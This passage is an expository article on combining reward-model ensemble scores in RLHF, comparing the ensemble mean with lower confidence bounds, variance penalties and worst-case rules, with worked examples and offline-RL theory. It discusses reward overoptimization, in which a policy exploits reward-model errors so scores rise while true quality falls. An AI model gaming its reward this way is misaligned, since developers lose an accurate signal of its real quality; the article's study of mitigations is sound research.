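# Lower confidence bounds and ensemble means in RLHF: how to set the penalty for reward-model uncertainty

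## What do the mean and the lower confidence bound of an ensemble compute?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to give the responses that people prefer. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then steers the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. RLHF is now part of post-training, the steps that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

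Reward models make errors, which are hard to locate with only one model. An ensemble is a set of reward models for the same task that differ in random seed, adapter or pretraining, and disagreement among them can hint at where the errors are. The training algorithm needs a single score for each response, so the models' scores have to be combined. The simplest rule is to average them, which gives the ensemble mean. The lower confidence bound is a more cautious rule that subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation from the mean, which lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. The developer has to choose this multiple, called the width of the bound.

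### From preferences to scores

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The judgments are noisy. Contractors who labelled the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

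Most reward models turn such pairs into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strength from pairwise contests. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = logistic(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between two scores means even odds. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players estimates who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss

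−log logistic(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over the data, where y_w is the response the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. The loss falls as the preferred response moves further ahead.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt therefore changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss, so the data do not determine the zero point of the scale. This is harmless for a single reward model but can cause problems in an ensemble, because each member may have a different zero point.

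### Optimizing against the scores

Developers use the scores in two main ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the language model in many small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this setting, the language model is called the policy.

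PPO usually works with a penalty for straying. Instead of the bare score, the algorithm maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response and π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the starting model. Over the policy's own responses, the log ratio averages out to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. Best-of-n has no such term, but KL divergence also measures how hard it selects. The divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 3.6 for n = 100 and only 8.4 for n = 12,500.

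Strong optimization exploits the reward model's errors as well as what it has learned correctly. Past some point, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Because measuring true quality with human labels is expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted numbers. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b).

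This design is now standard. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it with open models, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In some runs they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. But a gold model is itself a neural network, and a method that closes the gap between a small network and a large one may not close the gap between a large network and people. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) avoided synthetic labels by training on preferences from human annotators. They still relied on models to judge the results, using a larger reward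 model and, separately, a prompted language model.

### Four rules for combining the scores

RLHF with deep networks has used ensembles from the start. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using human comparisons of short clips. They fitted several reward predictors, normalized each one and averaged the results. They used the disagreement among the predictors only to decide which clips to show people next, not to lower any reward.

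Studies of language models have made ensemble members differ in several ways. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) saved memory by having three members share one large network. Each member had its own scoring layer and, in one variant, its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five whose members differed either in the fine-tuning seed or in the pretraining seed. Varying the pretraining seed takes much more compute.

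However the ensemble came about, it gives K scores r₁, …, r_K for a response. Their mean and standard deviation are

μ = (r₁ + … + r_K)/K and σ = √([(r₁ − μ)² + … + (r_K − μ)²]/K).

Four rules for combining the scores recur in the literature:

| Rule | Combined score | Coefficient to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | μ | none |
| Lower confidence bound | μ − kσ | width k |
| Variance penalty | μ − λσ² | λ |
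| Worst-case rule | lowest of r₁, …, r_K | none |

Zhang and colleagues define the lower confidence bound in this form, borrowing the idea of conservative estimates from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues subtract exactly one standard deviation, so their rule is the bound with k = 1. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, also penalize the standard deviation. Coste and colleagues compare the other three rules and call the variance penalty uncertainty-weighted optimization. Setting k or λ to zero gives the mean. Averaging reduces the noise in the estimate, which is a reason to use the mean by default, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns against treating it as the only correct choice, because each rule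 trades bias against variance differently.

In statistics, a lower confidence bound comes with a stated probability that the true value lies above it. A bound computed from the spread of five reward models has no such guarantee unless the spread is calibrated, meaning that it matches the errors the models actually make.

A wide lower confidence bound can be more pessimistic than the worst-case rule, which uses the lowest individual score. No member of a set of K numbers can lie more than √(K − 1) standard deviations below their mean. With five reward models the limit is 2, so a bound with a width of 2 or more standard deviations gives a combined score no higher than the lowest individual score.

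Coste and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues divide by K when they compute the variance, as above, but *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) divides by K − 1, the usual correction for a small sample. This makes the standard deviation about 12% larger for five models and about 22% larger for three. A width from a paper that uses one convention therefore needs a slight adjustment to be equivalent under the other.

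### Symbols

Papers differ much more in their symbols than in their rules, and they reuse the same few letters for different things, which makes the clashes easy to miss. The top row of this table gives the notation used from here on, including in formulas converted from other works.

| Work | Number of reward models | Width | Variance coefficient | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notation here | K | k | λ | β |
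| Coste and colleagues | k | – | λ | β |
| Zhang and colleagues | k | β | – | no symbol |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | no symbol | fixed at 1 | – | λ |
| Zhai and colleagues | N | β₂ | – | β₁ |
| Hahami and colleagues | K | – | λ | β |

Papers use the same symbols for different quantities. The β = 1 in Zhang and colleagues is not a KL coefficient, and the λ in Eisenstein and colleagues is not an uncertainty penalty. A reader who mistakes either one will misread the experiment. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), λ multiplies a general measure of uncertainty that is neither a standard deviation nor a variance. Aouad and colleagues write K for a limit on the KL divergence and β for the noise in preference labels. Lambert's book uses β for the KL coefficient in one chapter and λ with the subscript KL in another.

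### A worked example

Suppose that five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Response A gets 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 0.8, with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.51. Response B gets 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.06. A has the higher mean, but its scores vary more because the fifth model scores it far below the other four.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
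|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | 1.80 | 1.50 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 0.5 | 1.55 | 1.47 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 1 | 1.29 | 1.44 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | 1.54 | 1.50 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 2 | 1.28 | 1.49 | B |
| Worst-case rule | 0.80 | 1.40 | B |

We can't tell from the scores alone which answer is better. If the fifth model has correctly detected a flaw in A that the others did not, B is the better response. If the fifth model is wrong, using the bound with k = 1 means rejecting a good answer.

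The width at which the preference changes follows from setting the two bounds equal. A stays ahead as long as

μ_A − kσ_A > μ_B − kσ_B, that is, μ_A − μ_B > k(σ_A − σ_B).

Since A has the larger standard deviation, dividing by σ_A − σ_B gives the switch point

k* = (μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_A − σ_B) = 0.3/0.447 ≈ 0.67.

Below 0.67 the bound prefers A, above it B. (With the K − 1 convention the switch comes at 0.60.) The same steps for the variance penalty give

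λ* = (μ_A − μ_B)/(σ_A² − σ_B²) = 0.3/0.256 ≈ 1.17.

So a width of 1 and a λ of 1 pick different responses here. Factoring the difference of squares gives the relation between the two switch points, λ* = k*/(σ_A + σ_B). The conversion depends on the pair of responses, so no single λ reproduces a given k across a whole dataset. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every score halves λ* but leaves k* unchanged.

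Changing the width k can change which of two responses wins only if the response with the higher mean also has the larger standard deviation. If it has the smaller one, it wins at every width from zero upwards. Even when a switch is possible, two widths give different winners only if k*, the width at which the two bounds are equal, lies between them. The same reasoning applies to the n candidates in best-of-n sampling. Plotted against k, each candidate's bound is a straight line that starts at its mean and falls with a slope equal to its standard deviation. The candidate with the highest line at a given width wins, and as the width grows, the lead can pass only to candidates with smaller standard deviations.

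PPO responds to the width more gradually. Hahami and colleagues restate the known result that the policy maximizing the KL-penalized objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.1, the ensemble mean multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e³, or about 20, while the bound with k = 1 multiplies them by about 0.23. The multiplier falls continuously as k rises from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 at k*. PPO only approximates this policy, but the formula shows that a change in width too small to alter any ranking can still alter what the policy learns.

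When all responses to a prompt are equally uncertain, the bound subtracts the same kσ from each, so it ranks them as the mean does and best-of-n picks the same winner. In the formula for the ideal policy, every response's weight shrinks by the same factor, exp(−kσ/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalised. A variance penalty cancels in the same way. Only differences in disagreement between responses to the same prompt affect the result, not the overall level. Zhai and colleagues, for instance, subtract from each response's standard deviation the average over all earlier samples, which recentres the penalty without changing which response to a prompt comes out ahead.

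A constant shared by all the responses cancels, but a constant added to one reward model's scores can change the ranking by the lower confidence bound. Suppose the fifth model's scores for this prompt were one unit higher, at 1.8 for A and 2.5 for B. Its Bradley–Terry prediction would be the same, because B still leads by 0.7. Both ensemble means rise by 0.2, so A keeps its lead of 0.3, but A's standard deviation falls to 0.14 and B's rises to 0.40. The bound with k = 1 is now 1.86 for A and 1.30 for B, and A wins at every width. An arbitrary offset that does not affect the training loss has therefore reversed the ranking by the lower confidence bound and by the worst-case rule, but not the ranking by the mean.

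Eisenstein and colleagues identify this problem for rules that rely on the minimum or the median, and the arithmetic shows that it also affects rules that use the standard deviation. Their remedy is to add a small term to the training loss, the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the centre of every model's scores towards zero. Ouyang and colleagues instead shift their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations score zero on average, and Gao and colleagues shift theirs so that the starting policy's outputs do. These corrections are coarser, because a single shift per model removes an offset that is the same for every prompt but not one that varies between prompts.

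## Why subtract anything from the mean?

The lower confidence bound marks a response down when reward models disagree about it. The argument for doing so is that an algorithm searching for high scores mostly finds overestimates. If a response with a mean score of 1.8 were equally likely to be better or worse than that, and by the same amount, marking it down would only distort the estimate.

### The case for the mean

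Suppose the ensemble represented a correct posterior over r*(x, y), the true reward of response y to prompt x. The posterior is the probability distribution over that reward given prior beliefs and the preference data. A risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about the average outcome, should then pick the response with the highest posterior mean. The spread doesn't affect this choice, because a response worth 0 or 4 with equal probability is exactly as good as one worth 2 for certain.

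The same holds for a whole policy under a KL penalty. For a fixed policy π and prompt x, the expected objective is

Σ_y π(y | x) · E[r*(x, y) | data] − β · KL(π, π_ref).

The expected objective depends on the true reward r* only through its mean, because the reward term is linear in r* and the KL term does not contain it. Maximizing the ensemble mean under the usual KL penalty is therefore optimal if the ensemble mean equals the posterior mean.

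Subtracting a multiple of the spread can reduce expected reward in this setting. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) gives a simple example. One option has a known reward of zero. The others have a posterior standard deviation of s and a posterior mean of k·s, which is the amount the bound subtracts. Every option therefore has a lower bound of zero. Breaking the tie in favour of the known option loses k·s of expected reward, and this possible loss grows as the bound widens.

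Petrik and colleagues used a more cautious measure than expected loss, the shortfall from the best option that a decision-maker stays below with, for example, 90% probability. Even by this measure, choosing the highest posterior mean beats the bound in their example once the width passes a threshold, because avoiding an uncertain option can mean missing the best one. In their simulations, they found no width at which their version of the bound did better than the posterior mean.

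Averaging also has a merit that does not depend on the Bayesian argument. If each of K reward models has errors with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.6 of its original value, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5. The mean therefore already removes most of the error that differs between models, but it leaves the shared error and a remnant of the rest.

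### The optimizer's curse

When someone selects the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate, even if each individual estimate is unbiased. This happens because a high estimate can come from a high true value or a lucky error, and the top option tends to have both. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*.

Smith and Winkler illustrated this bias with three options whose true values are all zero and whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The bias shrinks as the true values move apart, because the errors then have less effect on which option is chosen, but it shrinks more slowly than they first reported. When the separation between true values equals one standard deviation of the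 error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 according to their 2007 correction to the simulations, up from 0.22 in the original paper. At that separation, the procedure picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value on average.

Choosing the response with the highest estimated reward tends to overestimate its reward, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates. The largest of 100 independent standard normal errors averages about 2.5, and the largest of 12,500 about 3.9. If best-of-100 sampling picks among equally good responses and the ensemble mean's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 reward units, the winner will look about 1.25 units better than it is. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 1.25-unit advantage corresponds to beating the other responses 78% of the time, but the true rate is 50%.

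When reward-model errors are unequal across candidates, picking the highest score favours the responses that the models score least reliably. When every candidate has the same error distribution and the same range of plausible true values, the one with the highest score is still the best choice given the scores, so inflation alone does no harm if only the ranking matters.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidate responses, 90 are ordinary, with a true reward of 0.5, and 10 are unusual, with a true reward of 0. The errors in the reward estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the ordinary responses and 1 for the unusual ones. The highest estimate averages 0.99 among the ordinary responses and 1.54 among the unusual ones, and picking the response with the highest estimate selects a worse, unusual one about 82% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation of the error from each estimate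 reduces this to about 31%.

In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call the same mechanism "spurious correlation". In their example, an algorithm estimates each action's reward by averaging the recorded outcomes. An action with only one recorded outcome can have the highest average just because its estimate is noisy. The errors average zero for any action fixed in advance, but not for the action the algorithm picks after seeing the estimates.

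### Why a correct prior would remove the bias

The Bayesian case for the mean survives the optimizer's curse, because a posterior mean is already corrected for it. Suppose that true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that an estimate has an independent normal error with variance s². The posterior mean is then

m + [τ²/(τ² + s²)] · (estimate − m).

This pulls every estimate towards the typical value m, and pulls noisy estimates furthest. With m = 0 and τ = 1, an estimate of 1.5 with an error of 1 shrinks to 0.75, while an estimate of 1.0 with an error of 0.2 shrinks only to 0.96, so the second response now ranks higher. After this correction, selection causes no disappointment on average, because the expected true reward of each response, given the data, equals its posterior mean, even for the response chosen using that data. Smith and Winkler recommend this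 kind of Bayesian adjustment as the remedy.

The lower confidence bound is only a rough approximation of shrinkage. Shrinkage lowers a high estimate more than a middling one with the same error and raises estimates below m, whereas the bound subtracts kσ from every estimate. The two agree most closely for the top-scoring candidates, which are the ones best-of-n sampling and PPO favour.

The spread of a reward-model ensemble mostly shows how much training outcomes vary between random seeds, and it lacks the guarantee that a correct posterior would give. The preference data may leave much more uncertainty than the spread shows. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, offer an extreme example. They partly trained one reward model with 2 billion parameters, froze its main network, and trained ten scoring layers on top, with only 20,480 adjustable parameters in total. The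 ten scores still disagreed considerably, with a median variance above 3 on each of four test sets. But all ten layers use the same internal representation of a response, so none of them can detect a factual error that the representation doesn't capture.

Shared training data causes the same problem in ensembles with separate networks. If the people who labelled the comparisons favoured long answers, every member learns to give long answers higher scores, and their agreement makes those scores look reliable.

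The scores also are not shrunk by the right amount. Early stopping and weight decay, which discourages large weights, restrain extreme scores somewhat, but developers do not set them to match the distribution of true rewards. Adding an explicit prior would not fully solve this. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a 2025 paper on online experiments, warns that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably most of all after selection, and proposes a more robust kind of shrinkage for this reason.

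Small ensembles would have another problem even if their members were true draws from a correct posterior. The average of five draws has a random error of about 0.45 posterior standard deviations relative to the posterior mean. If these errors were independent across responses, using that average to pick the best of 100 equally good responses would overstate the winner's reward by about 1.1 posterior standard deviations.

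### What offline learning proves about pessimism

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have studied this problem in detail because their algorithms cannot try out actions. RLHF is similar in that it must judge new responses from old comparisons. In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism means choosing actions based on a lower bound on each one's reward.

The main guarantee has a short proof in the simplest case, a single choice among responses. Suppose that for every response y the estimate μ(y) lies within a known margin Γ(y) of the true reward. Let y* be the best response and ŷ the one with the highest lower bound μ − Γ. Then

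r*(ŷ) ≥ μ(ŷ) − Γ(ŷ) ≥ μ(y*) − Γ(y*) ≥ r*(y*) − 2Γ(y*).

The first and last steps use the margin, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest bound. So the chosen response falls short of the best one by at most twice the uncertainty about the best one, however uncertain the other estimates are. Greedy choice, which takes the highest estimate without a penalty, has a weaker guarantee. Its shortfall can reach Γ(y*) plus the uncertainty about the response it picked, and selection tends to make that uncertainty large.

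Jin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for decisions over many steps. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes, as long as the data cover what the best policy would do, even if the rest of the dataset is poor. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than factors that depend on the size and length of the problem, when the shortfall is measured against the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

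The proof requires the margin kσ to exceed the true error for all relevant responses at once, and this is the hardest condition for a reward-model ensemble to meet. When all members make the same mistake, σ is close to zero, and no reasonable k makes the margin large enough.

A different analysis gives pessimism no advantage. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied a choice among n options, where option i has N_i recorded outcomes. They compared all rules that rank options by

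sample mean − k/√N_i.

A positive k gives a lower confidence bound, zero gives greedy choice, and a negative k gives an optimistic rule that favours uncertain options. A rule's worst-case regret is its largest expected shortfall from the best option across all problems with the given counts. All three kinds of rule come within a logarithmic factor of the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve, provided k is between −√(2 log(n/δ)) and +√(2 log(n/δ)), where δ is a small error probability.

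The worst case depends mostly on the least-sampled option. That option may be bad but look good, so the greedy rule keeps choosing it, or it may be good but have too little data, so the lower confidence bound rejects it. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) proves its limit on the lower confidence bound with a case of the second kind, in which the best option has the fewest samples and all others have fixed rewards.

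The earlier example with 100 candidates shows the same reversal if the ten unusual responses are now the better ones, with a true reward of 0.5 against 0 for the ordinary ones. Choosing the highest estimate then picks an unusual response more than 99% of the time. Choosing the highest lower bound does so 91% of the time with k = 1 and only 44% with k = 2.

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they measure success differently. Jin and colleagues divide the shortfall by the uncertainty about the best policy, so missing a good option that the data barely cover has little effect on an algorithm's score. Xiao and colleagues use the raw shortfall. They also showed that when the shortfall is divided by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value, the lower confidence bound is nearly optimal, while greedy and optimistic choice can do arbitrarily worse. Without such weighting,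 any algorithm that does well on one problem does far worse on another than a rule suited to that second problem.

Their results still give some reason to prefer the lower confidence bound when there are many options. The bound succeeds if the data cover at least one good option, while the optimistic rule requires data that cover all the bad ones. If the well-sampled options are a random subset, covering one good option is much easier. With ten options, five of them well sampled, there is at least a 99.6% chance that the bound has a better guarantee than the optimistic rule. The same argument favors the bound over greedy choice. This compares guarantees, not actual regret, but in simulations the bound and the optimistic rule each won half the time with two options, and the bound won on a growing share of problems as the number of options rose.

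RLHF probably resembles the favourable case more often than not, because the starting model already writes acceptable answers, the comparisons usually cover such answers, and most strange text is bad. It resembles that case less when the aim is to find answers better than any in the data.

The KL penalty complicates the comparison because it already keeps the policy near familiar responses. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that, without that penalty, greedy choice on a fitted reward model fails on some problems where a pessimistic version comes close to the best possible result. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the plain estimate is enough when the KL penalty is included. It comes within ε of the optimum with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, the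 same rate earlier work obtained with pessimism.

Their proof uses the fact that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal policy can change the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^(1/β). Data that cover the starting policy therefore cover every candidate policy to some extent. This helps less when β is small, because the number of comparisons the theorem requires contains the factor e^(2/β + 1), which is about 20 for β = 1 and about 1.3 billion for β = 0.1. Greedy choice may still do well at β = 0.1, but the theorem gives no practical reason to expect it.

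### Risk aversion is a separate reason

So far the aim has been to maximize expected true reward, so a penalty was useful only if it corrected the estimates. A developer might instead accept a lower average reward in exchange for fewer bad outcomes. That preference can justify a penalty even when the estimates are unbiased.

If the posterior for each response is normal, the bound exactly suits one version of this preference. The true reward then exceeds μ − kσ with a fixed probability, 84% for k = 1 and 95% for k = 1.64, so maximizing the bound maximizes a floor on the reward at that confidence level. Petrik and colleagues accept the bound for this purpose, though they reject it for minimizing regret.

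Banerjee and Gopalan proved a theorem about a related goal, avoiding a policy that is worse than the starting one. They assume that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, with a different variance for each response. They compare two policies that each maximize the estimated reward within a fixed distance of the starting policy. One of them, the variance-aware policy, uses a distance measure that gives more weight to moves towards high-variance responses. They prove that this policy is at least as likely as the other to improve on the starting policy. The theorem does not establish which of the two has the higher expected reward.

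The proof compares two probabilities. Write Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, r_i for the true reward of response i and s_i² for its noise variance. The chance of ending up no better than the starting policy is

plain policy: Φ(−Σ r_i² / √(Σ s_i² r_i²)); variance-aware policy: Φ(−√(Σ r_i²/s_i²)).

The second is never larger, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For two responses with true rewards of 1 and noise variances of 1 and 9, the formulas give 26% and 15%. The example also shows a weakness in the proof, which omits the constraint that a real policy's probabilities must add up to one. Under that constraint, shifting weight between two equally good responses does not change the expected true reward, so the result does not carry over directly to language models.

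Their experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, and a modified PPO that scaled the KL penalty by the ensemble's disagreement. It did not subtract kσ, and each policy trained on a single ensemble member, so the experiment did not compare the lower confidence bound with the ensemble mean. A larger reward model scored 40 variance-aware policies and 40 plain ones. The variance-aware policies averaged 0.22 with a variance of 0.012, and the plain ones 0.34 with a variance of 0.06. The starting model averaged 0.19. If the scores were normally distributed, about 39% of the variance-aware policies would fall below that average, compared with 27% of the plain ones. The variance-aware policies had the higher risk despite their lower variance because they improved so little on the starting model. A repeat with 100 policies fits the theorem better. The variance-aware policies averaged 0.41, the plain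 ones 0.43 and the starting model 0.15. Under the same assumption, about 2% of the variance-aware policies and 8% of the plain ones would fall below the starting model's average.

### When each case holds

A risk-neutral developer could choose between the ensemble mean and a lower confidence bound by measuring g(μ, σ), the average true reward of all responses with ensemble mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the developer knows nothing else about the responses, ranking them by g gives the highest expected reward. The ensemble mean is the right rule if g = μ, as it does when disagreement carries no further information about quality. If g = μ − cσ for some positive c, the right rule is the lower confidence bound with k = c.

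The second form is plausible when unusual responses are both harder to score and worse than they look, but less so when the models disagree about responses that are original and good. This can also change during training, since PPO keeps changing which responses the policy writes. A value of c measured on the starting model's responses may be too small once the policy has learned to exploit the reward models' errors.

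Risk aversion can justify the bound even if g = μ, but only if σ reflects how far the true reward could be from the mean. An ensemble whose members make the same mistakes also fails this condition, and the bound will make a risky response look safe.

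## Why must someone choose the width?

If the true reward of a response followed a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a developer would only have to pick a confidence level. That level would determine the width, with k = 1 for 84% and k = 1.645 for 95%.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses an interval of this kind where it is suitable. Its safety test estimates a safety measure for a newly trained language model from m independent samples and adds a margin to their average. The margin is the standard error (the samples' standard deviation divided by √m) times a multiplier from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the standard deviation being an estimate. The interval is exact only if the sum of the samples is normally distributed, but the samples are independent and their average estimates the right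 quantity. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are not independent, and their average might not approach the true reward however many there are.

### Disagreement is not error

A lower bound on the true reward has to cover errors that all the reward models share, but σ does not measure them. The standard error of the ensemble mean, σ/√K, does not measure them either, because it reflects only how much the mean would change with a new set of random seeds.

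How far σ falls short depends on the correlation ρ between the members' errors. If each error has variance s², the error of the mean has variance s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K], as in the earlier argument for averaging. The observed σ² averages only s²(1 − ρ), if the variance formula divides by K − 1. The mean's typical error is therefore

√(1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ))

times the typical spread, and the width for 95% coverage is 1.645 times this ratio. For five members, leaving aside the noise in σ itself, the formula gives these values:

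| Correlation of errors | Width for 95% coverage | Coverage with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 82% |
| 0.8 | 3.37 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 4.99 | 63% |

If the ensemble members' errors are independent, a lower bound with a width of 1 lies below the true reward more often than the textbook figure of 84%. If the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.9, the bound is hardly better than the plain mean, which lies below the true reward half the time. A developer can't compute ρ from the scores, because the error the members share cancels when one member's score is subtracted from another's. The developer has to estimate ρ from other evidence, such as new human judgments, or guess.

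Training more members shrinks 1/K but leaves ρ/(1 − ρ) unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes the same distinction in its theorem on reward ensembles, which compares a finite ensemble's average with the expected score over all training runs. The paper calls that expected score "potentially biased".

Experiments suggest that the error reward models share is large. Eisenstein and colleagues picked the best of n responses with one reward model and scored the winners with others. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network as the first gave the winners much higher scores than models with a different pretraining seed did. The members of an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore disagree too little about the responses that selection favours.

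Varying the pretraining seed reveals more of the error, but not all of it. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against such an ensemble to give helpful answers, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Three of the ensemble's five members had the same effect when used alone. They suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

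Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) compared disagreement with error directly in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They collected responses every ten steps of PPO training and measured the gap between the proxy's score and that of a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, the disagreement among three reward models of 3 billion parameters each did not rise steadily with that gap, and using five models did not fix this. When disagreement does not grow with the error, a width that covers small errors misses large ones, so no single k gives the same coverage throughout training.

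The spread also depends on how developers build the ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, trained 20 small scoring networks on top of one shared language model. To keep the networks diverse, a term in the training loss held each one near its own random starting weights. The best strength for this term ranged from 0 to 1 across base models. Changing the strength changes σ even when the preference data stay the same.

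*RewardUQ* uses k = 2 for this ensemble but k = 0.5 for a Bayesian method, which trains a single linear scoring layer and computes a standard deviation for its output from a formula. This fourfold difference within one study suggests that a width chosen for one kind of "standard deviation" should not be reused for another.

### Small ensembles measure spread badly

Even the part of the error that σ is supposed to capture is hard to measure with a few models. Hahami and colleagues point out that the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is about 71% for five members. The formula assumes normal scores, and under that assumption the standard deviation estimated from five members falls between 0.42 and 1.54 times its long-run value in 90% of cases. So two responses that should get the same penalty can get penalties that differ by a factor of three.

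Selecting the highest-scoring response makes the error in the estimated σ worse. Among 100 responses with the same underlying disagreement between five models, the smallest estimated σ will typically be about a quarter of the correct value. The plain mean favours responses that the models overestimate by chance, and the lower confidence bound also favours responses on which the models happen to agree.

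Student's t distribution can correct for a noisy σ, but only after someone decides how the ensemble members' scores relate to the true reward. If the scores scatter independently around the true reward, the width for 95% coverage is t/√K, where t is the 95% point of the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If the true reward is like one more draw from the same distribution as the scores, as it would be if the scores were draws from a correct posterior, the width is t · √(1 + 1/K).

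| Members | Relative error of the variance | Width if scores scatter around the true reward | Width if the true reward is like one more draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 1.69 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 71% | 0.95 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.58 | 1.92 |
| 20 | 32% | 0.39 | 1.77 |

For five members, the two assumptions give widths of 0.95 and 2.34 standard deviations, and either resulting bound can be called "the 95% bound". The larger width always puts the bound below all five scores, because no score can be more than 1.79 standard deviations below the mean when the standard deviation is calculated with K − 1. Neither assumption accounts for an error that the members share.

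### Searching more candidates requires a wider bound

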